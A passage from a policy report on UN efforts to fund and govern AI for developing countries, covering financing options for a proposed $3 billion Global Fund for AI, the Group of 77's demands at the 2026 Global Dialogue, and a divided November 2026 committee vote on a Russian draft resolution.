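| AI development bonds | Investors provide cash now and donors repay them later | Gavi's vaccine bonds | Donors must make binding promises |
| Debt swaps | A creditor cancels debt and the debtor spends an equal sum on AI | None given | Brings in no new cash |
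| Blended finance | Grants absorb part of the risk so that private investors back local firms | A UN scheme called Innovation Bridge | Needs firms that can earn a return |

To raise $3 billion from the transaction contribution, the platforms would have to apply it to $6 trillion of transactions at 0.05 per cent, or $30 trillion at 0.01 per cent. The airline charge for Unitaid, a global health agency, has limits as a precedent. It has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, which is less than Guterres wants for AI at the start. Passengers also pay that charge because governments such as France's put it into law, whereas a platform that joined a voluntary scheme would be giving away money that its competitors could keep.

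Bonds could raise money much faster. Under the vaccine scheme, donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and the cash goes immediately to Gavi, an alliance that pays for immunisation in poor countries. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years. Guterres suggests the same method for data centres. But AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, so donors could still be repaying investors in 2040 for machines that the recipient had scrapped a decade earlier. Bonds are better suited to buildings, power lines and long training programmes.

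In a debt swap, a government that owes a creditor $50 million might spend that amount on AI at home instead of repaying the debt. The country gains if the government would otherwise have repaid, because the money stays there. If the government would have defaulted, the swap obliges it to find money for AI that it did not have.

Guterres also proposes matching in-kind contributions, such as computing credits and courses, with countries that ask for them. Under his plan, companies could supply their services cheaply and in return gain access to new markets and a chance to recruit local talent. This commercial bargain may suit both sides, but a country that builds its public services on discounted credits will have to pay the full price once they run out.

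### Who would pay and who would decide

Governments and foundations would provide the fund's core money, in amounts they chose. Development banks would lend alongside the fund, and companies might invest or donate. Because no country would owe a fixed share, the fund could plan only as far ahead as donors had pledged money.

Guterres proposes a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and "other stakeholders, including representatives of beneficiaries" to make the operational decisions, but he does not specify the number of seats or the voting rules. His main model, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, gives recipient governments seats on its board in their own right, alongside donor governments, companies, charities and affected communities. It has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Seats matter to the G77 because whoever controls the committee would decide, for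 example, whether the fund may pay for chips from China, or whether a country must adopt a particular privacy law before it receives support.

Independent technical panels would assess projects, and a wider advisory group would give small donors and civil society a say "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, report on results every year and close once it had met its goals. Closing it makes sense for a scheme meant to lift countries into a tier where they can borrow, but less so for covering salaries and electricity, which a national centre has to pay for every year.

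Guterres also wants a coordination platform where existing funders would share plans and look for gaps. The platform would not distribute money, so donors could agree to it more easily than to the fund.

### From options to a $3 billion target

In September 2025, Guterres promised that he would "soon" begin consulting governments, potential funders and partners about a fund (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*).

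The digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that the G77 pressed for stronger commitments on AI capacity building and technology transfer in December, at the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development. The European Union and others wanted the text to favour no single technology and to stay in line with the Compact, and the final version mostly followed their approach. Richer countries could thus use the Compact, which developing countries had accepted fifteen months earlier, as a reason to go no further. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* repeats the Compact's language on partnerships and compute almost unchanged. It asks UN agencies to map their existing AI training and set up a fellowship for officials. It also invites the International Telecommunication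 Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, to form a task force on digital finance "within existing resources" and report in 2027. Its paragraphs on AI and finance do not mention a Global Fund for AI.

In a small but visible response to the fellowship request, ITU hosts an online overview of the AI fellowships and courses that UN bodies offer or plan.

Guterres announced a target for the fund in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which also produced the New Delhi Declaration. "Our target is $3 billion," he said, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He called this less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true of any company with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon, Apple or Alphabet. According to UN India (2026), the fund would build skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive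 ecosystems". The target is the top of the range in his 2025 report, and neither account of the speech mentions a new estimate of needs to support it.

The G77 raised financing again at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Guterres told the meeting on 6 July that private investment in AI infrastructure was nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He said he would "shortly" submit his recommendations for the fund to the Assembly. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that they were still to come eleven days later, in Shanghai. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) notes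 that the Co-Chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions.

On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, including support so that every country could apply it. The UN's news service wrote in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), carried by allAfrica, that he "has proposed" a fund, but it did not report that he had submitted the recommendations or that the Assembly had acted on them. The UN's accounts of his appearances in New York, New Delhi, Geneva and Barbados do not name any government, foundation or company that has pledged money toward the fund's target. Some donors may have made private promises or be waiting to see the terms.

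The proposed Global Fund for AI needs a few governments willing to contribute first and a new Secretary-General, from January 2027, who wants to keep asking them. Its lack of a legal form is not the obstacle, because UN agencies can set up a pooled fund without a treaty. The Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), for example, has existed since 2023. Its plans for 2026 include support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, wider use of digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) and open-source work. A donor that wanted to start small could use this fund, but none of these plans is for national computing centres.

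### What $22 million would buy

The fund's $3 billion target would come to about $22.4 million per country if it were divided equally among the 134 members of the G77. No one proposes to share the money this way, since the fund would start with the poorest countries, and members such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates hardly need it.

Suppose the country spends its share on a small national AI centre over four years, the longest period in Guterres's plan. The prices below are assumed round figures. The unit of computing capacity is the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022.

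| Item | Assumption | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 H100 chips | $40,000 each, with a share of servers and networking | $8.0 million |
| Electricity | 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $1.5 million |
| 40 staff | $50,000 a year each | $8.0 million |
| Everything else | Building, backup power, repairs, data collection, training | $4.9 million |

The centre would give a country with no AI specialists in public service a team of 40. The team could adapt an open-weight model to the country's main languages, run it for several ministries without sending data abroad, and test foreign systems before the government buys them.

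The centre would have far less computing power than a frontier laboratory. Running all year at 40 per cent of their top speed, 200 H100s would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), the unit developers use to measure the size of a training run. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The centre would need about eight years to match that, and its chips would be long out of date by then.

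Renting would avoid that problem. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, 200 rented chips would cost $4.4 million a year, so the $8 million for hardware would run out in less than two years and leave no machines behind. But rented chips need no building or local power station, and a ministry that needs them for only a few weeks at a time would save a great deal. The drawback is that the supplier can cut off access, which worries many developing countries.

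Staff cost as much as chips in this example, and are harder to keep funding. After four years the chips are paid for, but the centre still needs $2 million a year for salaries and several hundred thousand dollars for power. If the fund has closed by then, the government must pay for these itself. It would also compete for its engineers with foreign companies that pay far more than $50,000.

Split among only the 92 vulnerable countries, the $3 billion would give each about $33 million, enough to pay for the same centre for longer or for a larger one. The whole fund equals about 0.6 per cent of the half trillion dollars that private investors put into AI infrastructure in one year. The target could plausibly give countries a minimum level of AI capacity, but it is far too small to narrow the gap in computing power between them.

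### The network of capacity centres

The Advisory Body's other idea has advanced further. On 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue opened, institutions from several regions launched the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building in Geneva. The centres already existed or had a national sponsor, so the network could begin without a large fund. In his 2025 report, Guterres had invited states to create such centres and offer them to a UN-supported network that would help universities, companies and governments contribute in kind.

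Several countries claim a part in founding the network. It began as a joint effort by Saudi Arabia and Kenya at the General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* (2025) describes an event the two countries held in New York in September 2025 to promote it. The Saudi newspaper Okaz credits Kenya, the Saudi data and AI authority and a UNESCO-backed AI ethics centre in Riyadh. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) gives a leading role to a centre at Fudan in Shanghai, working with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries under the UN's digital office. Fudan's centre led the planning for an interim secretariat and for the network's detailed rules. These accounts are consistent if Saudi Arabia and Kenya started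 the project and a wider group then built it. The competing claims suggest that governments value the prestige of hosting a centre.

Fudan puts the membership at 19 countries and organisations, while Guterres said the day after the launch that more than 20 states had nominated centres. Both figures can be right, because a state can nominate a centre before the centre joins. Fudan names 13 countries and organisations whose representatives signed the cooperation framework at the launch: Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Vietnam and the African Union. Germany is the only traditional Western donor among them, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom is on the list.

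The members plan to develop shared courses, widen the use of open computing and open data, and exchange research and knowledge. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, promised that his office would support the network's main projects. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026), China's deputy representative in Geneva, Shen Jian, called the launch an important milestone. In Fudan's account, he also urged countries to provide more shared AI resources to the Global South.

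Fudan's detailed account gives no budget, and Guterres did not mention one in Geneva. The Advisory Body had wanted a network that would itself give researchers compute and data, but the plans members have announced so far depend on what each centre is willing to lend. A university in Guinea could get teaching materials and contacts quite soon. The owner of a powerful computer in Shanghai or Riyadh will decide whether the university gets time on it, and for which uses.

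### The AI 10 Billion initiative

Africa has a separate scheme that may move faster than the global fund. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries. If the name gives the total in dollars, the initiative is more than three times Guterres's worldwide target. Split evenly among 54 African countries, $10 billion would be about $185 million each, roughly eight times a country's equal share of the global fund.

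The two sums consist of different kinds of money, however. A development bank that sets out to "mobilise" a sum usually counts its own loans and the private investment that follows them, as well as grants. A loan for a data centre suits a country with paying customers for it, such as Kenya or Morocco. It suits Chad much less, because Chad would have to repay the bank even if nobody used the machines. Guterres's fund, at least in its core design, would offer the poorest countries grants, the kind of money they find hardest to get elsewhere. Even with more money, the African scheme would not cover Haiti, Laos or the Pacific islands, which are outside the bank's region.

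## What the Group of 77 asked for at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In the Global Digital Compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but left their membership, powers and funding for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks that settled those details between January and August 2025, and Kenya negotiated for the G77. The group has since used both bodies to press its demands on AI, most prominently at the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

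### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the Scientific Panel 40 members with three-year terms, no more than two of whom may share a nationality or an affiliation. One of the Panel's two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The Panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe how little computing power a region has but cannot tell a particular government to supply more.

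Governments and other participants meet in the Global Dialogue for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. One of its seven topics is capacity gaps, including gaps in access to AI applications and in high-performance computing skills. Another is open-source software, open data and open models. Neither body covers military AI.

On the day of adoption Iraq, which chaired the G77 in 2025, told the Assembly that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but would not compromise on its core priorities. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) names four: strong provisions on capacity building, a part in nominating the Panel, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies. (The group gives all its statements this title, so only the dates tell them apart.)

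On capacity building, the G77 secured a yearly discussion but no resources. The Assembly encouraged UN agencies to offer "tailored assistance" within their existing mandates and resources, and the clause on capacity gaps relies on existing mechanisms. The resolution does not mention technology transfer. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the two bodies would themselves build capacity through "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences", the UN reported. Pooled experience can help regulators draft laws, but it does not supply the computers that universities need to run their models.

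Governments can nominate experts for the Panel, but the Secretary-General chooses which 40 people to recommend to the Assembly for appointment. The Secretary-General runs an open call, so scientists can apply without their government's backing, and gives "due consideration" to governments' nominees. This process helps protect the Panel's scientific independence, which the European Union had made a priority, but it also limits how far the G77 can bargain over seats.

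The group lost most on the Dialogue's outcome. The third draft of the resolution asked the Assembly's president to appoint co-facilitators, the diplomats who run a UN negotiation, to lead consultations on an AI governance resolution. The fourth draft, published on 17 July 2025, dropped that request, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). In the adopted version, each Dialogue ends with a summary that its two Co-Chairs write themselves. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, as input to a review of the Compact. This matters because the G77 has enough votes to pass a resolution over objections, but a common understanding needs the agreement of the countries the group wants to persuade.

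The future of both bodies is also uncertain, as the Assembly may decide it when it reviews the Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Until then, the Secretary-General has to support them "within existing resources and mandates", while voluntary donors help delegates from developing countries with travel. In its statement of 8 April 2026, three months before the Geneva meeting, the G77 was still asking about progress on the travel funding.

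### The vote on the Panel

The United States joined the consensus on resolution 79/325, which created the Panel, but objected to the Panel six months later. When the Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the Panel came before the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The UN (2026) reported 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine).

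The American representative, whom Newsday names as Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition. The Panel publishes assessments and the Dialogue holds discussions, so neither can regulate anything. Her objection is stronger as a prediction, because the Dialogue's common understandings could become the basis for later rules, and the G77 has repeatedly asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI.

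The large majority included US allies in Europe and Asia. But the United States, which has the most computing power to share, had now formally objected to the forum where the G77 asks for access to it.

The group's members did not all vote the same way either. Paraguay and Tunisia, both members, voted differently from others in the group, and 72 of the UN's 193 member states have no recorded vote. Ukraine, which is not a member, abstained because it considered the Russian nominee too close to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank he helps to run.

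Uruguay, which became chair of the G77 in 2026, regretted the call for a vote. In the group's statement that day, it again asked for capacity building, affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. China urged the Panel to make capacity building a "core issue", and the Panel published its thematic brief on the subject nine months later.

### Six demands

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the G77 made eight statements about the Panel and the Dialogue. They overlap heavily, and six demands recur in varying wording.

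1. Permanent capacity building. In the G77's statement to the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, the group asked for capacity building to become "a permanent pillar of international cooperation". It wants help to go beyond isolated training and strengthen universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations.
2. Financing. At the Dialogue's launch in New York, in its statement of 25 September 2025, the group called for "affordable and sustainable financing". By May 2026 the phrase was "adequate, predictable and accessible financial resources".
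3. Technology transfer. The G77's statement of 13 January 2026 specifies that this should happen "in particular from developed to developing countries".
4. Fair access to data and infrastructure. In its statement of 8 May 2026, the group listed data, computing resources, foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), broadband and energy. Access should be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory".
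5. Policy space. This is UN language for a government's freedom to choose its own laws and industrial policies. The group rejects any single model of AI governance and wants international rules to respect national sovereignty and development priorities.
6. A say in the rules. Developing countries want to take part in writing technical standards as well as political agreements, with the UN at the centre of the process.

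The sixth demand is partly about logistics. In April the group asked the Co-Chairs to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations are small, and a country with two diplomats in Geneva cannot take part in three meetings at once. It also asked them to explain whether there would be interpreters.

The G77 also made requests outside the six headings. It wants companies and technology platforms to be accountable for their actions, and it wants governments to consider AI's effect on jobs, especially in countries with weak social protection. In April it complained that the draft programme left out AI's environmental impact, including data centres' use of energy and water and the mining of critical minerals, many of which come from developing countries. It repeated the complaint on 13 May.

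Some of the demands conflict. A government that receives advanced American chips will probably have to allow checks that it does not pass them on. The chips would meet the fourth demand, but the checks would limit the government's policy space, which is the fifth. A donor may also want to audit a fund's spending or set security rules for a shared computing centre. The G77 does not say which conditions its members would accept. A joint position would be hard to reach, because a country in debt may agree to intrusive checks that the United Arab Emirates, which can pay for its own chips, would refuse.

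In Geneva the G77 proposed judging success by "whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships", rather than by the number of meetings and statements. This test is useful because it focuses on what countries receive, but it is very easy to pass because the group set no baseline, quantity or date. One country that gained a training course and another that signed a partnership agreement would both count. A harder test might count how many of the 134 members have a public computing centre of a given size by 2028, and how many can still pay its staff two years later.

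The test also measures access, although the group says in the same statement that the next divide will be about the capacity to shape technology. A ministry that subscribes to a foreign chatbot gains access, but it cannot inspect or change the model, or keep it if the supplier leaves the market.

### Where the demands go beyond agreed wording

The General Assembly encouraged technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" in resolution 78/311. The G77 left that condition out of all eight statements. It asked for transfer "on fair and equitable terms" on 8 May 2026 and "on concessional and preferential terms" on 13 May.

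The second phrase comes from the 1992 Rio compromise on green technology but leaves out the condition "as mutually agreed", which developed countries had won in return.

Suppose a company licenses a medical imaging model for $500,000 a year. On mutually agreed terms, a hospital network in Malawi would pay that price, less any discount the company was willing to give. On concessional terms it might pay $50,000, and somebody else would have to cover the other $450,000. The G77 does not say whether that should be the company, its home government or an international fund. If a fund pays, the company has little reason to object, and the dispute shifts to donors' budgets.

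By July the group had stopped specifying terms for technology transfer. It told the Dialogue only that such transfer must remain an integral part of collective efforts. The group may not have softened its position, because governments were not negotiating a text in Geneva and leaving the terms open commits it to nothing. But a developed country that wants to keep the phrase "mutually agreed terms" can point out that the group's most prominent statement does not contradict that wording.

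The January wording also differs from the agreed text of Resolution 78/311, in which the General Assembly appealed to developed countries and to "those developing countries in a position to do so". By asking for transfer in particular from developed countries, the G77 puts less pressure on its own richer members and on China. The group also said in May that the countries and corporations controlling AI are "mainly from the North". That is true of the United States and its companies, but it plays down the role of China, the second-largest AI power, which speaks alongside the group.

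By contrast, the G77's position on finance softened between April and July. In April the group objected that the Co-Chairs' outline did not mention the Global Fund for AI. In July it did not name the fund and asked governments to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation. The Compact asks only for voluntary options, whereas "predictable" money suggests payments that a treasury can plan around for years. Voluntary finance can be predictable if donors sign long pledges, as they do for Gavi's vaccine bonds, but the G77 did not ask for such pledges in Geneva.

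The group went furthest politically on trade restrictions. In April it wanted the Dialogue to consider "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions that one country imposes without a Security Council decision. In May it said that measures restricting technology flows "must be carefully examined". This is a more direct criticism of export controls than the paragraph on a non-discriminatory business environment in resolution 78/311, which mentions no restrictions. However, a government could carefully examine its chip controls without lifting any of them.

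The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries in Geneva, goes further than the G77. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for technology transfer to be "mandated", the Global Fund to be established, and outcomes to be "measurable, financed, and auditable". Requiring such outcomes would fix most of the weaknesses in the G77's test.

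Mandatory transfer would be much harder to arrange. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government can in some cases license a patented drug without the owner's consent, and the published patent explains at least part of how to make it. A closed AI model is a secret file on its developer's servers, and a ministry in Lusaka cannot order a company in California to hand it over. Only the company's home government could enforce the mandate, and the United States has denied that the UN should deal with the subject at all.

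### What the Co-Chairs took up in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. CADE gives these figures in its account of the Co-Chairs' Summary, which puts total attendance at more than 3,000. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, far more governments took part in the Dialogue than in the AI initiatives outside the UN that the Advisory Body had examined in 2024.

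The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador (a G77 member) and Estonia, reported four areas of "emerging convergence". *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office (ODET), lists these as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (particularly children's), and international cooperation. The table compares the G77's strongest wording on each demand with what governments had already agreed and with these four areas.

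| Demand | G77's strongest wording | Already agreed at the UN | The Co-Chairs' four areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity building | "A permanent pillar of international cooperation" | The Assembly "resolves" to step up cooperation (resolution 78/311) | "Essential", with no mention of permanence |
| Financing | "Adequate, predictable and accessible" | A request for voluntary options (Compact) | "Sustained investment" |
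| Technology transfer | "On concessional and preferential terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" (resolution 78/311) | "Access to relevant technologies and resources" |
| Access to data and infrastructure | "Equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" | Partnerships on open models, open data and compute (Compact) | Recognition that divides in computing power and data persist |
| Policy space | "Full respect" for it | Help that follows recipients' "needs, policies and priorities" (resolution 78/311) | No mention |
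| A say in the rules | Participation in standards and decisions "must be ensured" | A developing-country co-chair for each body (resolution 79/325) | "Inclusive and interoperable approaches" |

The G77 had the most success with its diagnosis of the problem. The Co-Chairs wrote that benefits depend on building capacity and "not access alone", which is close to the group's argument. They also listed computing power, data, skills and institutions among the divides that determine which countries can develop and govern AI.

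The Group of 77 worded its proposed remedies loosely. "Access to relevant technologies" could mean a licence, a cloud account or a free download, all of which may leave the owner in control of the technology. The Group also asked for "sustained investment" without saying who should invest. A private company could meet that request by building a data centre in Nairobi for its own customers, even if no Kenyan university could afford to use it.

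The four areas also give the UN a smaller role than the G77 did. The G77 had called the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" and said that member states must stay at the centre. The four areas state that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform". A country that wants to write the real rules elsewhere could easily accept that wording. The four areas also leave out sanctions and the environment.

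The Co-Chairs' record of their observations carries less weight than a resolution because no government had to approve it. Developing countries can quote its passage on capacity in later negotiations, but donors can reply that they never agreed to the wording.

### Safety and limits on developing countries' own AI

The G77 treats AI as "first and foremost, a development issue", but in May it also raised concerns about algorithmic bias, surveillance, manipulation, job losses and the erosion of smaller languages. It called for meaningful human oversight and said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". The group wants safeguards that go beyond companies' promises, although it accepts purely voluntary arrangements for finance.

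In its eight statements, the G77 does not mention the most extreme risks, such as humans losing control of advanced AI or the use of AI to make biological weapons. Nor does it mention a limit on the size of training runs. The Panel's preliminary report and the discussions in Geneva did touch on the safety of frontier AI. According to Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, both acknowledged that AI's capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks. When the G77 summarised the Panel's report for the Dialogue, it highlighted the findings on concentration and unequal access.

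In July the group said that the safety principles of transparency, accountability and human oversight are essential but must come with "concrete support" so that all countries can apply them. In May it had warned against standards that many countries "may lack the capacity to implement". There is a good argument for this condition. A regulator with no engineers cannot test a model, and a testing rule that only rich countries can follow might keep a Ghanaian company's products out of foreign markets while doing little to make them safer.

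The argument is weaker for the most powerful systems, because almost all of them come from a few companies in the United States and China. Limiting those companies would not require a testing laboratory in every country. Developing countries would benefit from the limits too, since a pandemic that began with AI-assisted biology would hit hardest where hospitals are weakest. If governments put off agreeing on frontier safety until the capacity gap had closed, they could wait for decades.

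The G77 does not offer to accept limits on its own members' AI. It wants developing countries to achieve "technological autonomy" and to "establish and scale their own AI capabilities", and it says that governance should "support, rather than constrain, development pathways". This language would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that capped training runs everywhere. But it is not a refusal, because nobody at the Dialogue had asked the group to accept such a cap in return for benefits. Any common answer would also have to suit both China, which has frontier laboratories to protect, and members without such laboratories, such as Chad.

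Pakistan, a G77 member, was more specific at the General Assembly in September 2026. It backed calls to pace the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Pakistan could thus support a slowdown in principle but reject one that locked in the current ranking of countries. In the same week, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye, which is outside the G77, called for a UN convention on AI.

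The G77's foreign ministers held their fiftieth annual meeting in New York on 25 September. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), they said that developing countries had formed the group in 1964 in response to unequal systems, including those of trade, finance and technology, and that these systems persist. They also insisted that UN80, the Secretary-General's programme for reorganising the UN, must address developing countries' priorities. This demand is directly relevant to AI because the Panel and the Dialogue depend on the UN's existing staff and money.

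### Critics and organisers

Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, question the assumption behind most of the G77's demands. In their view, the Dialogue treated greater access to AI as good in itself. They argue that this obscures who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and whether it works in development projects at all. The Turkish experiment with mathematics students gives their doubts some support, but the Indian eye-screening programme shows that AI can bring large benefits where a health system is ready to use it. The G77's insistence on institutions and local control partly answers the criticism, provided that governments are also free to decide that a project does not need AI.

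Aneja and Gupta also found that speakers in Geneva rarely said who was responsible for the harms they described. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosures by AI companies and "enforceable red lines", and to hold regular regional meetings with their own resources. They recognise that the UN cannot impose any of this through the Dialogue, and the United States stayed outside the meeting or on its margins. Their more practical suggestion is that the Dialogue give regulators disclosure requirements for AI models, procurement standards and ways to report incidents. A small country could use these without American consent, for example by refusing to buy a system whose maker will not disclose how it was tested.

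Other campaigners are blunter than the G77 about who holds power. In a joint statement issued before the Dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance said that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI and control more than 90 per cent of its data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The G77 can hardly name China in this way, because it issues its statement as "the Group of 77 and China".

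The South Centre's main complaint is that developing countries may come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data. It wants governments to classify such data as a sovereign resource and share in the profits. The G77 makes the point more gently, calling data a strategic asset for development and not merely a commodity. Control over data, particularly health records or recordings of little-documented languages, could give poorer countries bargaining power. It could also backfire, because withholding language data makes it harder for anyone, including local developers of open models, to build systems that work well in that language.

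The organisers' case for the Dialogue rests mostly on who took part. The Co-Chairs held about six months of consultations, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, as Aneja and Gupta acknowledge. Before the meeting, Co-Chair Egriselda López of El Salvador said success would be defined by "every voice, perspective, experience, and contribution", the ITU (2026) reported. The G77 applies a different standard, under which voices and statements count only once countries receive something. The other Co-Chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, hoped for AI's "San Francisco moment", after the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. Both remarks predate the criticism, so they are not replies to it, and neither addresses enforcement.

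The Co-Chairs heard directly from civil society on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, when they spoke at a meeting of campaigners, academics and companies in Geneva. The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* describes the meeting. The Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praises the Co-Chairs' "careful stewardship" but also lists gaps in the discussions and changes for the next round.

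That round takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page names the Co-Chairs as the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a G77 member, and South Korea, whose president has proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country misses out on AI's basic benefits. They will run the consultations on common understandings, which give the G77 its first chance since resolution 79/325 to get its demands into text that other governments agree to within the Dialogue. The group will have to decide whether to hold out for "concessional and preferential terms" or accept "mutually agreed terms" again in exchange for something it can measure.

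## The divided General Assembly committee vote of November 2026

In late November 2026, Russia put a draft resolution on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. Russia was trying to get a text through the UN before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, where governments are due to look for common understandings on AI. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release summarised in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

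All 193 UN members sit on the committee. Its approval is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, which was due to consider the draft in December. Abstentions do not count towards the majority, so 79 votes were enough, though they came from only 41 per cent of members.

Accounts of the vote differ on its date and the number of abstentions, but neither difference affects the outcome. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, the date of the press release. But the Russian news site Vesti (2026) reported the result at 06:31 Moscow time that day, which was 22:31 on 24 November in New York, so the committee must have voted by then. Several Russian reports, and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), give 42 abstentions instead of 47. They draw on Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, or on Russian news agencies, so they may all be repeating one count.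 The UN's figure of 47 is probably the better one, but EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions in a trade vote on the same day, and someone may have copied the number from one vote to the other.

### What the draft contains

Russia sponsored the 13-paragraph draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, the newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported. The draft is mainly meant to review the first yearly cycle of the Panel and the Dialogue and to confirm governments' support for both. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs had already published an 18-page summary of that cycle on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Unlike that summary, a resolution records every delegation's position.

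The draft's aims include technology transfer, stronger technological capacity, cultural and linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and an end to the digital divide, according to the Russian mission's account as relayed by the legal news agency RAPSI (2026). Most of these aims also appear in resolution 78/311 of 2024. The online newspaper Vek (2026) reports that the draft also raises a newer concern, that a few companies and states could monopolise AI, and calls for wider access to the technology for developing countries. Neither outlet mentions a sum of money or says whether technology would be transferred on "mutually agreed terms".

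The accounts also describe the UN's role differently. RAPSI says the draft confirms a "central coordinating role" for the UN in the global discussion of AI, while EconoTimes describes a role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI in development. A coordinator can expect other forums to fit in with its work, so a government that prefers to settle AI rules elsewhere could much more easily accept the UN as a convener that provides a venue and an agenda.

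The draft requires that human rights be respected, protected and promoted throughout an AI system's life cycle. This wording is milder than that of the American-led resolution of March 2024.

### Objections of procedure and of substance

| Speaker | Stated position | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally | Substance |
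| Ireland, for the European Union | It departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions have begun | Procedure |
| United Kingdom | The vote showed that the text has no consensus | Procedure |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Their objections are mainly procedural | Procedure |
| Russia | The draft creates no duplicate processes | Procedure |
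| Cuba | Developing countries need a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting its rules | Substance |

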